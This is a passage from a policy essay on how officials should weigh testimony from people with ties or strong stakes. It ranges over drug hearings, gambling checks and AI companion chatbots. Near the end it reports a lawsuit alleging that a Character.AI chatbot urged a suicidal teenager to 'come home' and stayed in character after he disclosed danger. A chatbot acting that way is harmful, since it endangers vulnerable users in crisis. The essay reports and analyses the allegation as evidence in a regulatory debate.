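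The sums are harder to determine because most groups that publish amounts give only ranges, such as "more than $1 million". Of the 59 groups that published amounts, 11 clearly got at least a tenth of their revenue from industry, 20 clearly got less, and the share was unclear for the other 28. Small groups may depend more on companies. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* reports a survey of 289 group leaders, whose groups had a median revenue of nearly $300,000. Two-thirds of the groups took industry money, and 12% of those got more than half their income from it.

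The closest study of money and official decisions comes from England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses new treatments and the health service must provide the ones it recommends. NICE invites patient groups to send evidence and nominate speakers. *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment* (Mandeville, Barker and colleagues, 2019) examined 53 groups that contributed to 41 appraisals published in 2015 and 2016. It found that 38 of the groups (72%) had taken money from the maker of the treatment or of a competing one, in the year they contributed or the year before.

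NICE's committees knew about only 30 of the 144 ties that the researchers found. NICE's rules did not require groups to declare 71 of the others, because NICE asked for a declaration only when a group nominated a speaker. A group could therefore send written evidence about its funder's drug without mentioning the funding. The rules did require groups to declare the remaining 43 ties, but the committees were still not told. Jeremy Taylor, who led an umbrella body of patient groups, had expected another attack. Even so, in *Financial interests of patient organisations* (2019), he called the analysis fair and the recommendations reasonable, though he doubted that it showed anything new.

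*How are patient inputs considered in HTA*, a later analysis of 15 appraisals of treatments for ultra-rare diseases, found that in five submissions NICE had asked patient groups whether they had links with the tobacco industry, but had not asked about drug-company money.

### Who speaks at FDA hearings

Before deciding on a new drug, the FDA may ask a committee of outside experts to review the evidence and vote. Most committee meetings include about an hour for members of the public to speak. The FDA's decision matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of 298 cases between 2010 and 2021, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings* (2025).

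In one of the first counts of speakers' ties to companies, Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad read the transcripts of 28 meetings of the FDA's cancer drug committee from 2009 to 2014. They identified 103 public speakers, nearly a third of whom had company support, TechNewsLit reported. Prasad said industry was using the public's speaking time for a "second presentation", according to ecancer's *Uncovering the financial ties of advocates for cancer drug approval*. Other researchers checked 112 speakers at meetings on pain drugs and found that about 20% disclosed a tie. Another 5% had an undisclosed earlier tie, and 13% had an undisclosed tie of unclear date, MDedge reported.

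The largest count, by Leah Rand and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, covers 1,481 testimonies at 161 FDA drug advisory meetings between 2015 and 2023. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* reports that 82% of speakers supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest, a tie, usually financial, that gives a witness a reason to favour one outcome. Speakers who disclosed a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug than those who didn't.

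That gap is smaller than it may sound. Taken at face value, the figures imply that about 87% of speakers with a tie supported approval, against about 78% of the rest. If the FDA had turned away everyone who disclosed a tie, support would have dropped only from 82% to 78%. Earlier studies found a stronger link. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found that the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial ties. In the newer count, the odds are a little under twice as high. Some speakers with ties may not have disclosed them, which would make the real gap larger.

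Speakers' personal experience mattered more than who had funded them. Among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, often from a clinical trial, 99% wanted the FDA to approve it. Few drugs satisfy 99% of the people who take them. Patients who didn't benefit from a drug, or who stopped taking it because of side effects, seldom testified, and Rand told the Harvard Gazette that the reason for their absence is still an open question. Public-health advocates, such as those from Public Citizen, were the only group of speakers that mostly opposed approval, with 72% against.

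### Choosing speakers and changing minds

Suppose 1,000 people take a drug in a trial and 300 believe it helped them. The company asks the trial's doctors to suggest patients who might like to speak, and flies ten of the 300 to Maryland to address an FDA committee. All ten tell the truth as they see it. The committee hears ten successes out of ten, although ten participants drawn at random would have included about three. This selection effect skews the testimony without changing what any patient believes.

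A grant might also lead a charity to believe its funder's account of the evidence, or to keep quiet about the price of the funder's drug.

An official needs to know whether the company only selected the speakers or its money changed their opinions, because the two call for different corrections. If the company only selected them, she can believe a speaker's account of their own life as readily as a volunteer's, but she can't learn from the speakers' agreement how often the drug works. If the money changed their opinions, she has to doubt the individual accounts too.

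There is good evidence that drug companies select which patients and patient groups to support. As Rand pointed out, most patients can't afford to attend a Wednesday afternoon meeting at FDA headquarters, so the drug's maker flies them in. In her study, 44% of patients and relatives disclosed a company tie, which for most of them was travel funding. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 17 meetings on opioids and found that some speakers came because the drug's maker asked them to. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* (Hennessy, Fahey and Larkin, 2024) cites evidence that companies are more likely to fund groups that fit their products, and that they deal more with a group when a relevant drug is coming up for review. Companies sometimes provide the money to start a group.

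The evidence that money changes opinions is thinner. In the survey of 289 group leaders, 22 (8%) said they felt pressure to conform to their corporate donors. That could be an underestimate, since people are bad at noticing a gradual influence on themselves. Hennessy and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that doctors who receive payments from a company prescribe more of its drugs, which gives some reason to suspect a similar influence on patient groups.

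When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention consulted on guidelines for prescribing opioids, groups with money from opioid makers were significantly more likely than groups without it to oppose the guidelines, as Mandeville and colleagues recount. The money may have influenced the groups' positions, or the makers may have picked groups that already disliked limits on opioids, perhaps because their members were in constant pain. A comparison made at a single point in time can't distinguish these explanations. A better study would track groups' positions before and after their first grant, or compare groups that got a grant with similar groups that were refused one.

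Mandeville and colleagues could not test for either effect at NICE because every reply in their sample supported the treatment, leaving no disagreement to explain. NICE consults on its draft decisions only when it is inclined to reject a treatment. They also tested whether undisclosed ties were associated with NICE's decisions, but the result was inconclusive because there were so few decisions.

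In their figures, a contributing group had money from the maker of the treatment on 73 occasions and from a competitor on 71. At least one of these was true on 92 occasions, so the group had money from both on 52. A group funded by both has no obvious financial reason to prefer either company's drug, but it does have one to want the health service to pay for new drugs in general, which its members probably want anyway.

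### Flibanserin

Flibanserin is a daily pill for women distressed by low sexual desire. In 2010 an FDA committee voted 10 to 1 that its maker had not shown the drug worked, and unanimously that its benefits did not justify the side effects. The maker sold the drug to a small company, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, which applied again in 2013 with another trial, and the FDA refused again.

Sprout then backed a campaign called Even the Score, which presented the refusals as sexism. According to The Hastings Center's *The Score is Even*, the campaign hired a former head of the FDA's Office of Women's Health and paid consumer groups to press the agency. The campaign claimed that men had 26 drugs for sexual dysfunction and women had none. Officials could check that claim, and it was misleading because none of the men's drugs was approved for low desire.

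In October 2014 the FDA held a meeting to hear from women with the condition. Doctors had recruited some of the patients, and many participants acknowledged that interested companies had paid for their travel. According to slides from that day (FDA, 2014), the agency publishes a report after such meetings to inform its reviewers and the industry of what patients said. So when a company helps bring patients to a meeting, its choice of patients can shape the official record of what patients want.

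The committee met again in June 2015. One woman told it that she was missing her son's first birthday to be there, "desperately looking for help" to recover part of her marriage. Sprout had paid for her trip from Indiana, according to MediaPost's *FDA Panel Recommends Approval For Controversial Female Libido Pill*. MDedge reported that opponents pointed to the trials, in which women on the drug had at best eight more satisfying sexual experiences a year than women on a placebo. The drug could also cause low blood pressure and fainting, especially with alcohol, and the alcohol interaction study had included only two women.

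The two sides were mostly arguing about different things. The patients were right that their distress was real, and their opponents agreed. Silcox, speaking for a research centre that takes no drug-company money, called the problem "real and distressing" in *NCHR Testimony Before FDA Advisory Panel on Flibanserin*. The committee had to decide whether a small average benefit was worth the risk, and a woman's account of her marriage is little help with that. The FDA later estimated that the share of women who improved meaningfully was about ten percentage points higher on the drug than on the placebo. Many women improved on the placebo too, so a woman who felt better on flibanserin could easily be wrong about why.

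The committee voted 18 to 6 for approval, on condition that the company do more than put warnings on the label, according to Healio's *FDA committee recommends ADDYI approval to treat hypoactive sexual desire disorder* (2015). The FDA approved the drug that August. Within two days, Valeant, a larger company, agreed to buy Sprout for about $1 billion. *Sirens of Hope, Trolls of Fury and Other Vocal Creatures* describes the approval as a victory for "pharma-crafted patient advocacy".

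Sprout's chief executive more or less agreed, crediting a change in the conversation that put "the patient voice at the center". The company had also submitted new safety data, so the speakers weren't solely responsible for the outcome. But the evidence on how well the drug worked had hardly changed since the FDA refused to approve it in 2013.

Holman and Geislar (2018), in *Sex Drugs and Corporate Ventriloquism*, argue that companies can co-opt programmes meant to bring citizens into science. They found that patients with industry ties were more likely than those without to describe low desire as a biological problem and to tell of their own success with drugs. Selection could produce that pattern without any coaching, since a company would prefer speakers who already saw their trouble as something a pill could fix. A committee can therefore hear a one-sided account of both what the problem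 is and how well the product works.

The FDA has kept the approval in place, loosening the drug's alcohol warning in 2019 and extending the approval to postmenopausal women under 65 in December 2025.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, is a useful comparison because the patients failed to persuade the committee and the FDA approved the drug anyway. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identical trials with about 3,300 people and stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. After Biogen added the last months of data, one trial showed that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, while the other showed no benefit. Scans found brain swelling in about a third of the patients on the high dose, though many had no symptoms.

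The committee met online in November 2020 because of the pandemic, so nobody had travel costs. Patients and relatives asked for approval, and Public Citizen opposed it. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest US charity for the disease, also supported approval, arguing that the FDA should weigh the uncertainty in the data against the certainty of what the disease would do to people without treatment. The association had taken money from Biogen, though this was a tiny part of its income. Asked whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten committee members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

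In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab without going back to the committee. It reasoned that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, later worked with Rand on the count of FDA speakers, so he already had a view when he did that research.

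Officials defending the approval said that patients were willing to accept some uncertainty in return for earlier access. Patients are the right people to ask about that, but the ones who speak at a public hearing are probably the most hopeful.

The Alzheimer's Association criticized its donor Biogen days after the approval, calling the drug's price of $56,000 a year unacceptable. It later campaigned for Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to cover the drug. Coverage was in Biogen's interest, but many families wanted it too.

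Medicare decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, Congress investigated its approval, and Biogen eventually withdrew it, as AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* recounts. The investigators criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen before the approval. Those private contacts may well have influenced the decision more than patients' public testimony did.

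Advocates had won a similar fight in 2016 over eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys. An FDA committee voted 7 to 3 that there was not enough evidence of benefit, but the head of the agency's drug centre overruled her reviewers and approved the drug. One of them, Ellis Unger, objected that listening to patients about what matters to them is different from approving drugs on "anecdotal testimony that is not corroborated by data", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*.

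Unger's distinction is sensible, but the FDA has never turned it into a rule for hearings. The Greenwall Foundation's *Ethics and Effects of Individual Patient Testimonies in Public Health Decision Making* notes that no regulatory or ethical guidance covers what role patients' testimony should play in committee votes or FDA decisions. The question now comes up less often because the FDA held only 11 advisory committee meetings from January to 6 November 2025, compared with 38 in 2024, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills.

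### Disclosure, funding caps and better samples

The usual remedy is disclosure. The FDA encourages public speakers to declare their ties but doesn't require it. At the 17 opioid meetings that GAO examined, speakers made a disclosure statement in 109 of 137 presentations, and most said they had no relevant interest. In the other 28, speakers made no statement, so the committee could not tell whether they had anything to declare. McCoy and colleagues want a law requiring companies to publish their payments to patient groups, as France already does.

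Scotland's equivalent of NICE requires more disclosure than most such bodies. Patient groups have to give details of their drug-company funding with each contribution, and the published appraisal states what share of the group's income it makes up. Stating the share is much more useful than a yes or no, since in the NICE sample the median group got about 3% of its income from drug companies, but one got nearly 70% from three manufacturers.

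Disclosure also has a more basic limit: it describes only the people who testify. A committee that learns the company paid for eight of its ten speakers to fly in still has not heard from the patients who stayed at home. Hennessy and colleagues add that disclosure can backfire, because someone who has declared a tie may feel free to stop worrying about it.

Caps on funding have a similar weakness. A group could limit what it takes from any one donor, and Mandeville and colleagues suggest that groups avoid a company's money for at least a year before and after endorsing its product. These limits might prevent dependence and some of the changes of opinion that come with it. But a company could still choose who speaks by paying for their travel, since ten return flights cost a few thousand dollars, which would fit under almost any cap. It would be better for the agency to pay for travel itself,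 or to let people speak by video, so that patients the company would not have chosen can also take part.

A public agency can also seek out the people who are missing. In 2020 the FDA issued guidance on collecting representative patient input, as part of a series on patient-focused drug development. It advises researchers to decide what they want to know, and about which population, before they recruit anyone, and then to choose a suitable sampling method. The strongest method is to draw people at random from a list, so that each has a known chance of selection. Where that is impossible, researchers can deliberately include people who differ in characteristics such as severity of illness, age and background. Asking whoever is easiest to reach is cheap and quick, but the results may not apply to anyone else.

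The guidance is written for people doing research to support a medical product, who don't have to follow it, and it does not apply to public hearings. If it did, a hearing would fail almost all of its advice, because the speakers are whoever was willing and able to come. Even a perfectly representative sample of women on flibanserin could show the FDA only how many were satisfied, not what the pill had done.

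### What would count as a tie for an AI user

The ties that speakers declare at drug hearings suggest what a regulator might ask people who write in about chatbots.

| Tie at a drug hearing | Possible equivalent for an AI user |
|---|---|
| The company paid for travel or lodging | The company gave her a free subscription, credits or early access to models |
| The company asked her to speak | The company, or someone working for it, asked her to write in |
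| She is a paid consultant or adviser | She earns affiliate commission, sponsorship or income from characters she built |
| She leads a group that takes company grants | She moderates a forum that the company runs or pays for |
| She has been an expert witness in a related case | She is suing the company, or is working for someone who is |

Free access should count as a tie to the company only when it is given selectively. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without paying, and an offer open to everyone gives no user a special reason to please the company. A free upgrade that the company gave to one user and could take away is a tie, though a small one. A paid subscription is not a tie, because the user is paying the company.

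Affiliate income deserves the most suspicion. A user who earns a commission on each new subscriber loses money if a rule discourages people from signing up, and the more persuasive she is, the more she earns. Her account of her own friendship with the chatbot may still be true.

Moderators are harder to classify because many are unpaid volunteers. But they decide which posts stay up and may decide which surveys and petitions members see. They can therefore select who speaks, as a drug company does when it buys speakers' plane tickets, even if they have no tie to the AI company and don't realize they are doing it. An official who receives a survey from an online community should ask who ran the forum, what they removed, and how they told members about the survey.

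The questions should also cover ties that give a witness a reason to testify against the company. NICE's committees were less likely to know about money from competitors than about money from a treatment's own maker. Someone who earns commission from a rival app has a reason to complain about Replika, and a plaintiff has a reason to describe the harm in terms that suit her case, though neither reason makes the complaint false.

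There do not seem to be any figures on how common ties to AI companies are among users. Most #Keep4o protesters are unlikely to have been paid by OpenAI, since they were asking regulators to investigate it. Still, a form that asks only "Do you have a conflict of interest?" would probably miss many of the ties that exist. The patient groups that Mandeville and colleagues consulted had staff and accounts, yet they still asked for clear guidance with examples of what to declare. An individual writing about a companion she loves is even less likely to realise that six free months of the premium version might count.

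## Gambling consultations and opposed personal testimony

Users with no tie to a company can still be mistaken about their own lives. With gambling, researchers can measure how mistaken they are, because online operators record every bet. Gambling also gives officials a harder problem than vaping or drug hearings usually did, because sincere people with first-hand experience of the same product want opposite rules. Between 2020 and 2026, British officials heard from bettors who resented checks on their finances and from people who had seen gambling wreck their own lives or their children's.

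### Gamblers' estimates and operators' records

In *Accuracy of self-reported gambling frequency and outcomes*, researchers invited 40,000 customers of an Australian betting site to say how much they had won or lost in the past 30 days, then compared the answers with the site's accounts. Of the 514 who gave a figure, only 21 (4%) were within 10% of the actual amount, and 333 (65%) had lost more than they said. Gaming machine players did no better. In *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers' Understanding of Past & Future Spending*, only four of the 153 players estimated their monthly spending to within 10% of the real figure, and those who guessed too low did so by 78% on average.

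Gamblers do not always err in that direction. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* describes an earlier study in which Braverman and colleagues compared 2,259 online gamblers' recollections with their account records. About half overestimated their losses, and between 23% and 48% underestimated them, depending on the game. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was off by no more than the person's average bet. By that standard, 13% were accurate about the past three months and 7% about the past year.

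The evidence on whether heavier gamblers misreport their losses more is mixed. *Self-Reported Losses Versus Actual Losses in Online Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2016) found that, among 1,335 Norwegians, people who had lost more had more trouble estimating their losses. Braverman and colleagues found larger errors among people with gambling problems. But in the Australian study, people with smaller losses made larger errors. Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers measure errors in dollars or as a percentage of the loss. Someone who lost $20 and reports $40 is off by 100%, while someone who lost $5,000 and reports $4,000 is off by only 20%, although the second error is fifty times as large in dollars.

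Individual errors can cancel out in a group. *How accurate are self-reports?* (2026) linked a Finnish population survey to an operator's records and found that the answers were surprisingly accurate on average, even though some people guessed far too high and others far too low. But errors cancel only when they go both ways. When the National Opinion Research Center surveyed Americans in the late 1990s, gamblers' answers implied that they had won a net $3 billion at casinos over the past year, although casinos had taken more than $20 billion from them.

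These studies limit what an official can learn from a user's account of her experience. The woman who wrote about her sleep is still the best witness to whether she feels rested. But she has to reconstruct her total hours for a month from memory, and if she writes that she talks to her chatbot "about an hour a day", the true figure could be much higher or lower. Adding half to every such estimate would make many of them less accurate. Officials would do better to ask for the record, since AI companies can tell when a user sent each message, and a user can attach her own chat history to a letter.

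Even the studies of accuracy relied on volunteers. The 514 Australians were 1.3% of the customers the researchers invited, and people who had lost a lot of money may have declined because they didn't want to look at their losses.

### Bettors and horse racing against the checks

In December 2020 the British government opened a call for evidence on its gambling laws, and by March 2021 it had received about 16,000 submissions. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *High stakes* (2023), the white paper that followed, proposed two kinds of check on online gamblers. Once someone had lost £125 in a month or £500 in a year, the operator would search public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy. Once someone had lost £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days, a credit reference agency would supply more detailed information about debts. Officials estimated that the lighter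 check would reach about 20% of accounts and the stricter one about 3%.

The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, consulted on the details from July 2023. British horse racing, which takes a share of bookmakers' income, campaigned against the plan. In early November the chief executive of the Jockey Club started a petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Stop the implementation of betting affordability/financial risk checks*. It had passed 100,000 signatures by the end of the month, after the trainer Nicky Henderson wrote to Racing TV customers, according to Racing and Sports (2023). That was enough to secure a debate, which MPs held on 26 February 2024.

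The petition warned that bettors might have to prove they could afford their hobby after losses "as low as £1.37 per day", which is £500 a year. But at that level the plan was to search public records, and bettors would not need to provide payslips or bank statements unless the search found cause for concern. In the *Background* to its decision, the Gambling Commission wrote that some respondents had learned of the plan from campaigns and the trade press, and wrongly believed that operators would check every account or that the state was capping what people could spend. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and it did not say how many people held these beliefs.

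Racing bodies also ran surveys. The largest, organised by the British Horseracing Authority (BHA), which governs the sport, drew 14,465 replies. Racing Post's *More than half of punters prepared to bet significantly less* reports that 52% said they would bet much less on British racing, or stop, if the checks came in. One in four said that a bookmaker had already checked their finances, and 63% of those had refused and either stopped betting or gone to another bookmaker.

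The Commission hired a research firm, Yonder, to run its own survey of 1,000 online gamblers, with quotas for age, gender, region and social class. According to the Gambling Commission's *Exploring gambler attitudes towards Financial Vulnerability and Financial Risk Check proposals* (2024), 14% said an operator had checked their finances in the past year, and 74% supported the proposals. Self-selection could explain the gap between 14% and one in four if bettors who had been through a check were keener to answer. But racing bettors may also face more checks than online bingo players, and the two surveys aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

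Yonder's sample was much better than the BHA's, but its respondents watched three short videos that the Commission had made to explain its proposals. The 74% therefore measures support among people who had just heard from the body proposing the plan. Support was lower among the people the checks would affect most, at 56% among gamblers with four or more active accounts and 54% among those whose answers to a standard questionnaire suggested a gambling problem.

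In a separate Racing Post survey, covered by Gaming Intelligence, 97% of respondents said they were better placed than the government to decide what they could afford. The studies of accuracy give some reason to doubt them, because someone who thinks he lost £200 when he lost £900 will misjudge what he can afford. But he knows his income and what he has promised to pay for, and a regulator doesn't. The 97% figure is strong evidence that these bettors dislike being overruled, but weak evidence about whether they spend within their means.

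### People harmed by gambling

According to the Commission's account of the consultation, other respondents thought the proposals too weak, including some gamblers and academics and many people with experience of gambling harm. Some wanted lower thresholds or checks on every customer. GamCare, a charity that runs support services, based its submission to the earlier call for evidence on the more than 40,000 people it helps each year and on a survey that hundreds of people answered.

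Bereaved parents were among the most prominent campaigners. Liz and Charles Ritchie founded the charity Gambling with Lives after their son Jack, who had been addicted to gambling since his teens, died by suicide in 2017 at 24. In 2022 a coroner found that gambling had contributed to his death and that the information and treatment available to him had been badly inadequate. The inquest helps anyone weighing the parents' testimony because it examined the same events independently, with access to records and other witnesses.

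Bettors and families disagree more about what should be done than about what happened. A man may truthfully say that a bookmaker demanded his payslips although he could easily afford his losses, and a mother may truthfully say that nobody asked her son anything while he ran up debts. Together, their accounts suggest that operators were checking the wrong people, and doing so intrusively. A check that uses existing credit data and requires nothing from most customers would address much of both complaints.

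Personal accounts could not settle the conflict over thresholds. To choose between £500 and £5,000, an official needs to know what proportion of people at each level are in financial trouble and how many of the others would find a check burdensome.

### What the regulator decided

The Commission announced its first decisions in May 2024, and several favoured the bettors. According to its *Summary of checks overall*, it dropped the proposal to use people's postcodes and job titles, which nine in ten of the BHA's respondents had opposed. It also dropped the annual threshold behind the £1.37 figure, reasoning that most people who reached it would already have reached the monthly one. The light checks began that August for people who had deposited a net £500 in 30 days, and the threshold fell to £150 in February 2025. The Commission postponed any decision on the stricter checks until it had run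 a pilot that would not affect customers.

*Affordability checks explained and how to respond to the Gambling Commission consultation*, a guide in the trade paper Racing Post, pointed out that someone who won £5,000 two weeks before the Cheltenham Festival and then lost £1,000 of it on the first day would trigger a check. Readers can see that this objection is sound without knowing how the writer feels about racing. The Commission later decided to count net deposits instead of net losses, so a person betting with earlier winnings would not trigger a check.

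On 7 July 2026 the Commission decided to go ahead with the stricter checks in stages. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) sets out the thresholds:

| | Aged 25 and over | Under 25 and other high-risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, largest operators only | over £5,000 net deposits in 24 hours | over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | over £1,000 in 24 hours, or £3,000 in 90 days | over £750 in 24 hours, or £2,000 in 90 days |

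Fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed the first-stage limit for adults aged 25 and over, so people who had asked for checks on everyone got very little of what they wanted.

The Commission's main findings from the pilot were that high-spending customers were two to five times as likely as the wider population to have defaulted on a debt in the past year, and two to four times as likely to have a debt management plan. These ratios are better evidence than either side's stories, but they do not show how common financial trouble is among high spenders without the underlying rates. If 2% of the wider population had defaulted, for example, 4% to 10% of high spenders would have defaulted and at least 90% would not. The ratios also do not show that gambling caused the debts, though an operator may have good reason to stop sending free-bet offers to someone in arrears whatever the cause.

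The second finding was that 97% of people above the thresholds could be assessed without handing over documents. Bookmakers replied that credit agencies had given inconsistent results in the pilot, so many more customers would still have to produce documents, according to Racing Post's *Punters slam intrusive and invasive affordability checks*. These claims could both be true, because an agency may return a result that leaves the bookmaker unsure what to do. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, answered for the Commission that when agencies disagree, one has most likely missed some of a customer's difficulties, and that routine document requests after an assessment would serve no regulatory purpose.

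Outsiders could not judge this dispute in July, because the Commission declined to publish the full pilot data until the autumn. The BHA complained about the delay, and MPs on the Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked why racing would have no place in the groups working out the details. The Commission's acting chief executive, Sarah Gardner, replied that the Commission had engaged "extensively" with racing and that the groups were for operators and credit agencies, according to TrueNicks' *Gambling Commission Refutes Racing's Engagement Claims*. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* that the Commission named the groups in November and said it would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

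### The lived-experience panel and the contented gambler

The Commission also takes advice from a panel of people harmed by gambling, including people affected by someone else's gambling. It set up a temporary group in 2020, advertised for 12 advisers that October, and replaced the group with a permanent Lived Experience Advisory Panel the following year. Focus Gaming News' *British regulator creates permanent panel on gambling harm* reports that the temporary group influenced new controls on online slot machines. Panel members agree with the Commission on which topics to work on, and their role is only advisory.

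The Gambling Commission's recruitment rules address some of the problems that patient groups have. Its job advertisement *Lived Experience Advisor* (2023) ruled out people with conflicts of interest, such as senior managers of charities funded to work on gambling. It also ruled out members of other lived-experience panels, so that the same few people would not sit on every panel.

Charities' funding was an issue because many of them, including GambleAware, which commissioned much of Britain's treatment and research, had relied on voluntary contributions from gambling companies. The white paper proposed replacing these with a compulsory levy, partly to guarantee independence, and GambleAware closed in March 2026 after the levy took effect. Industry funding did not always produce results that suited the industry. When GambleAware paid Ipsos to poll the public about the financial checks, which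 stood to cost operators money, the public was broadly in favour.

The panel probably also leans towards people in recovery, a bias that conflict-of-interest rules cannot remove. Someone in the middle of an addiction is unlikely to apply for an advisory post, especially as the Commission publishes members' names. People in recovery can explain how they got into trouble and what helped them out, but they may know less about what would reach someone still betting every night. Some may also generalise from their own recovery. A person who stopped only by giving up gambling completely may have little faith in deposit limits, which could work well for someone with a milder problem.

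People who gamble without harm, the large majority of gamblers, have no seat on it. Nearly half of British adults gamble in a given month, and the white paper put the number with a gambling problem at around 300,000. In response to a freedom-of-information request asking who represented unharmed gamblers, the Gambling Commission said it reached them through surveys, research and other engagement. Operators have their own advisory group, the Industry Forum, whose first chair was a former chief executive of the BHA and former managing director at the bookmaker Ladbrokes.

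The racing industry claimed to speak for contented gamblers, but the people it could mobilise were keen bettors, some of whom stood to face checks. A woman who bets £5 on the Grand National each April has little reason to sign a petition or join a panel, because neither side's preferred rule would affect her much. A representative survey is probably the best way to take her into account, since officials mainly need to know how many people like her there are and whether a rule would bother them.

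Chatbot regulators face the same gap, because casual users seldom write in. If a regulator set up a panel of chatbot users on the British model and recruited only people who had come to harm, its members could give good advice about warning signs but would be poor judges of how much a two-hour reminder would annoy everyone else.

### Bereaved parents and the symmetry test

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after forming a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued the company in 2024, alleging that its chatbots had harmed his mental health and that it had neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots* (2025). In 2025 she testified to California legislators three times, twice for Senate Bill 243 and once for a related bill, according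 to CalMatters' *Megan Garcia*.

The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, relied on her story. In a letter to colleagues that August, the Office of Senator Padilla (2025) described her son's death alongside that of Adam Raine, a California teenager. Raine's parents had just sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o, the model that the #Keep4o protesters were campaigning to save. The bill became law, and it requires companion chatbot operators to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to an AI and should take breaks.

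Garcia has every feature that would lead a sceptic to discount an attached user's testimony. She is deeply invested in the outcome, she chose to come forward, and she was suing the company when she testified. This is not a criticism of her, but an official who discounts one group's testimony for these reasons must be ready to discount the other's. The symmetry test is to imagine the same kind of claim, with the same support, coming from the other side's witness, and ask whether the official would give it the same weight.

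Regulators could accept much of Garcia's testimony no matter who gave it. She knows firsthand whether the company ever contacted her. Her lawyers alleged that a chatbot urged her son to "come home" shortly before he died, and anyone with the chat logs can check that. If the logs confirm it, this one case is enough to prove that such a failure can happen and to show how, since the product stayed in character after a boy disclosed that he was in danger. An engineer can work on that problem without knowing how many other children it has affected.

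Parents are less reliable about what they did not see. *Level of Agreement Between Problem Gamblers' and Collaterals' Reports* compared gamblers' reports of their losses with those of a partner, parent or other close person. The two agreed only fairly well, even though the pairs had signed up for the study together and had probably talked about the losses. Most parents know less than that about a teenager's private chats, so logs are a much better guide than memory to how long a child spent with a bot and what the chats contained.

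It is harder to know whether a boy would have lived without the chatbot, and a parent's grief does not help answer that question. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is already in despair, and the logs would then show despair and heavy use together even if the chatbot had made little difference. A parent may also badly need an explanation. A parent's admission that the child was already struggling deserves extra weight, for the same reason as Chen's admission that her AI character had become an addiction.

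Testimony like Garcia's is strong evidence that chatbots sometimes contribute to a death, but almost no evidence of how often they do. Whether they contributed to five deaths a year or five hundred, a committee with time for a few witnesses would hear from a bereaved parent.

An attached user who says that GPT-4o talked her out of suicide should get the same treatment. If her logs show that she described a plan, the model responded well and she called a friend that night, they are good evidence that a chatbot can help in a crisis, and they may show how. She cannot know that she would have died without it, or how many others it helped. An official who accepts Garcia's story as proof of an epidemic but dismisses this one as an anecdote is applying a double standard, and so is one who does the reverse.

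The same standard will not always produce equal evidence. A death leaves a certificate and often an inquest, but a prevented suicide usually leaves no official record. Even if a chatbot prevented as many deaths as it contributed to, officials would find the harm much easier to document. They can allow for this by looking for benefits in sources such as logs that users agree to share and comparisons of crisis rates between people with and without access.

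How much the missing numbers matter depends on the rule. A protocol for responding to suicidal messages places little burden on other users, so a handful of confirmed failures can justify it, and attached users who want chatbots to stay available have no obvious reason to object. Banning companion chatbots for adults would take them away from a great many people, so a legislature needs to know the rates of harm and benefit first.

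Some California bills would help supply those rates. In April, the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) announced that children's chatbot bills that include a public mechanism for reporting incidents had advanced. Incident reports are also self-selected, and calculating a rate from them requires the number of children using each product, which the companies know. The mechanism would collect only reports of harm, so a legislature that wanted to weigh harms against benefits would have to measure the benefits separately.

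## How accurate attached AI users are about their chatbots

Researchers can check some of what attached AI users say, just as they could check gamblers' memories against betting accounts. The #Keep4o protesters said that ChatGPT was sending their messages to a model they had not chosen, and they were largely right. They also said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy, but the evidence on that is weaker than either side claims. Many attached users also say that their chatbot does them good. Trials give little support to this, though probably few of the participants were attached to a chatbot.

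### Whether newer models lost their empathy

*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, by Michael and Anastasia Keeman of the research company Keido Labs, tested the claim about empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts, each with ten messages from an imagined user, such as a lonely retiree or a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. The Keemans sent each script five times to GPT-4o and to two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, collecting 2,100 replies in total. A language model scored each reply on six qualities, including empathy and how well it recognised a crisis.

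On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83. Differences that small could easily arise by chance. Given the spread of scores, GPT-4o is unlikely to have been ahead by more than about 0.2 points. Scores for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while scores for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

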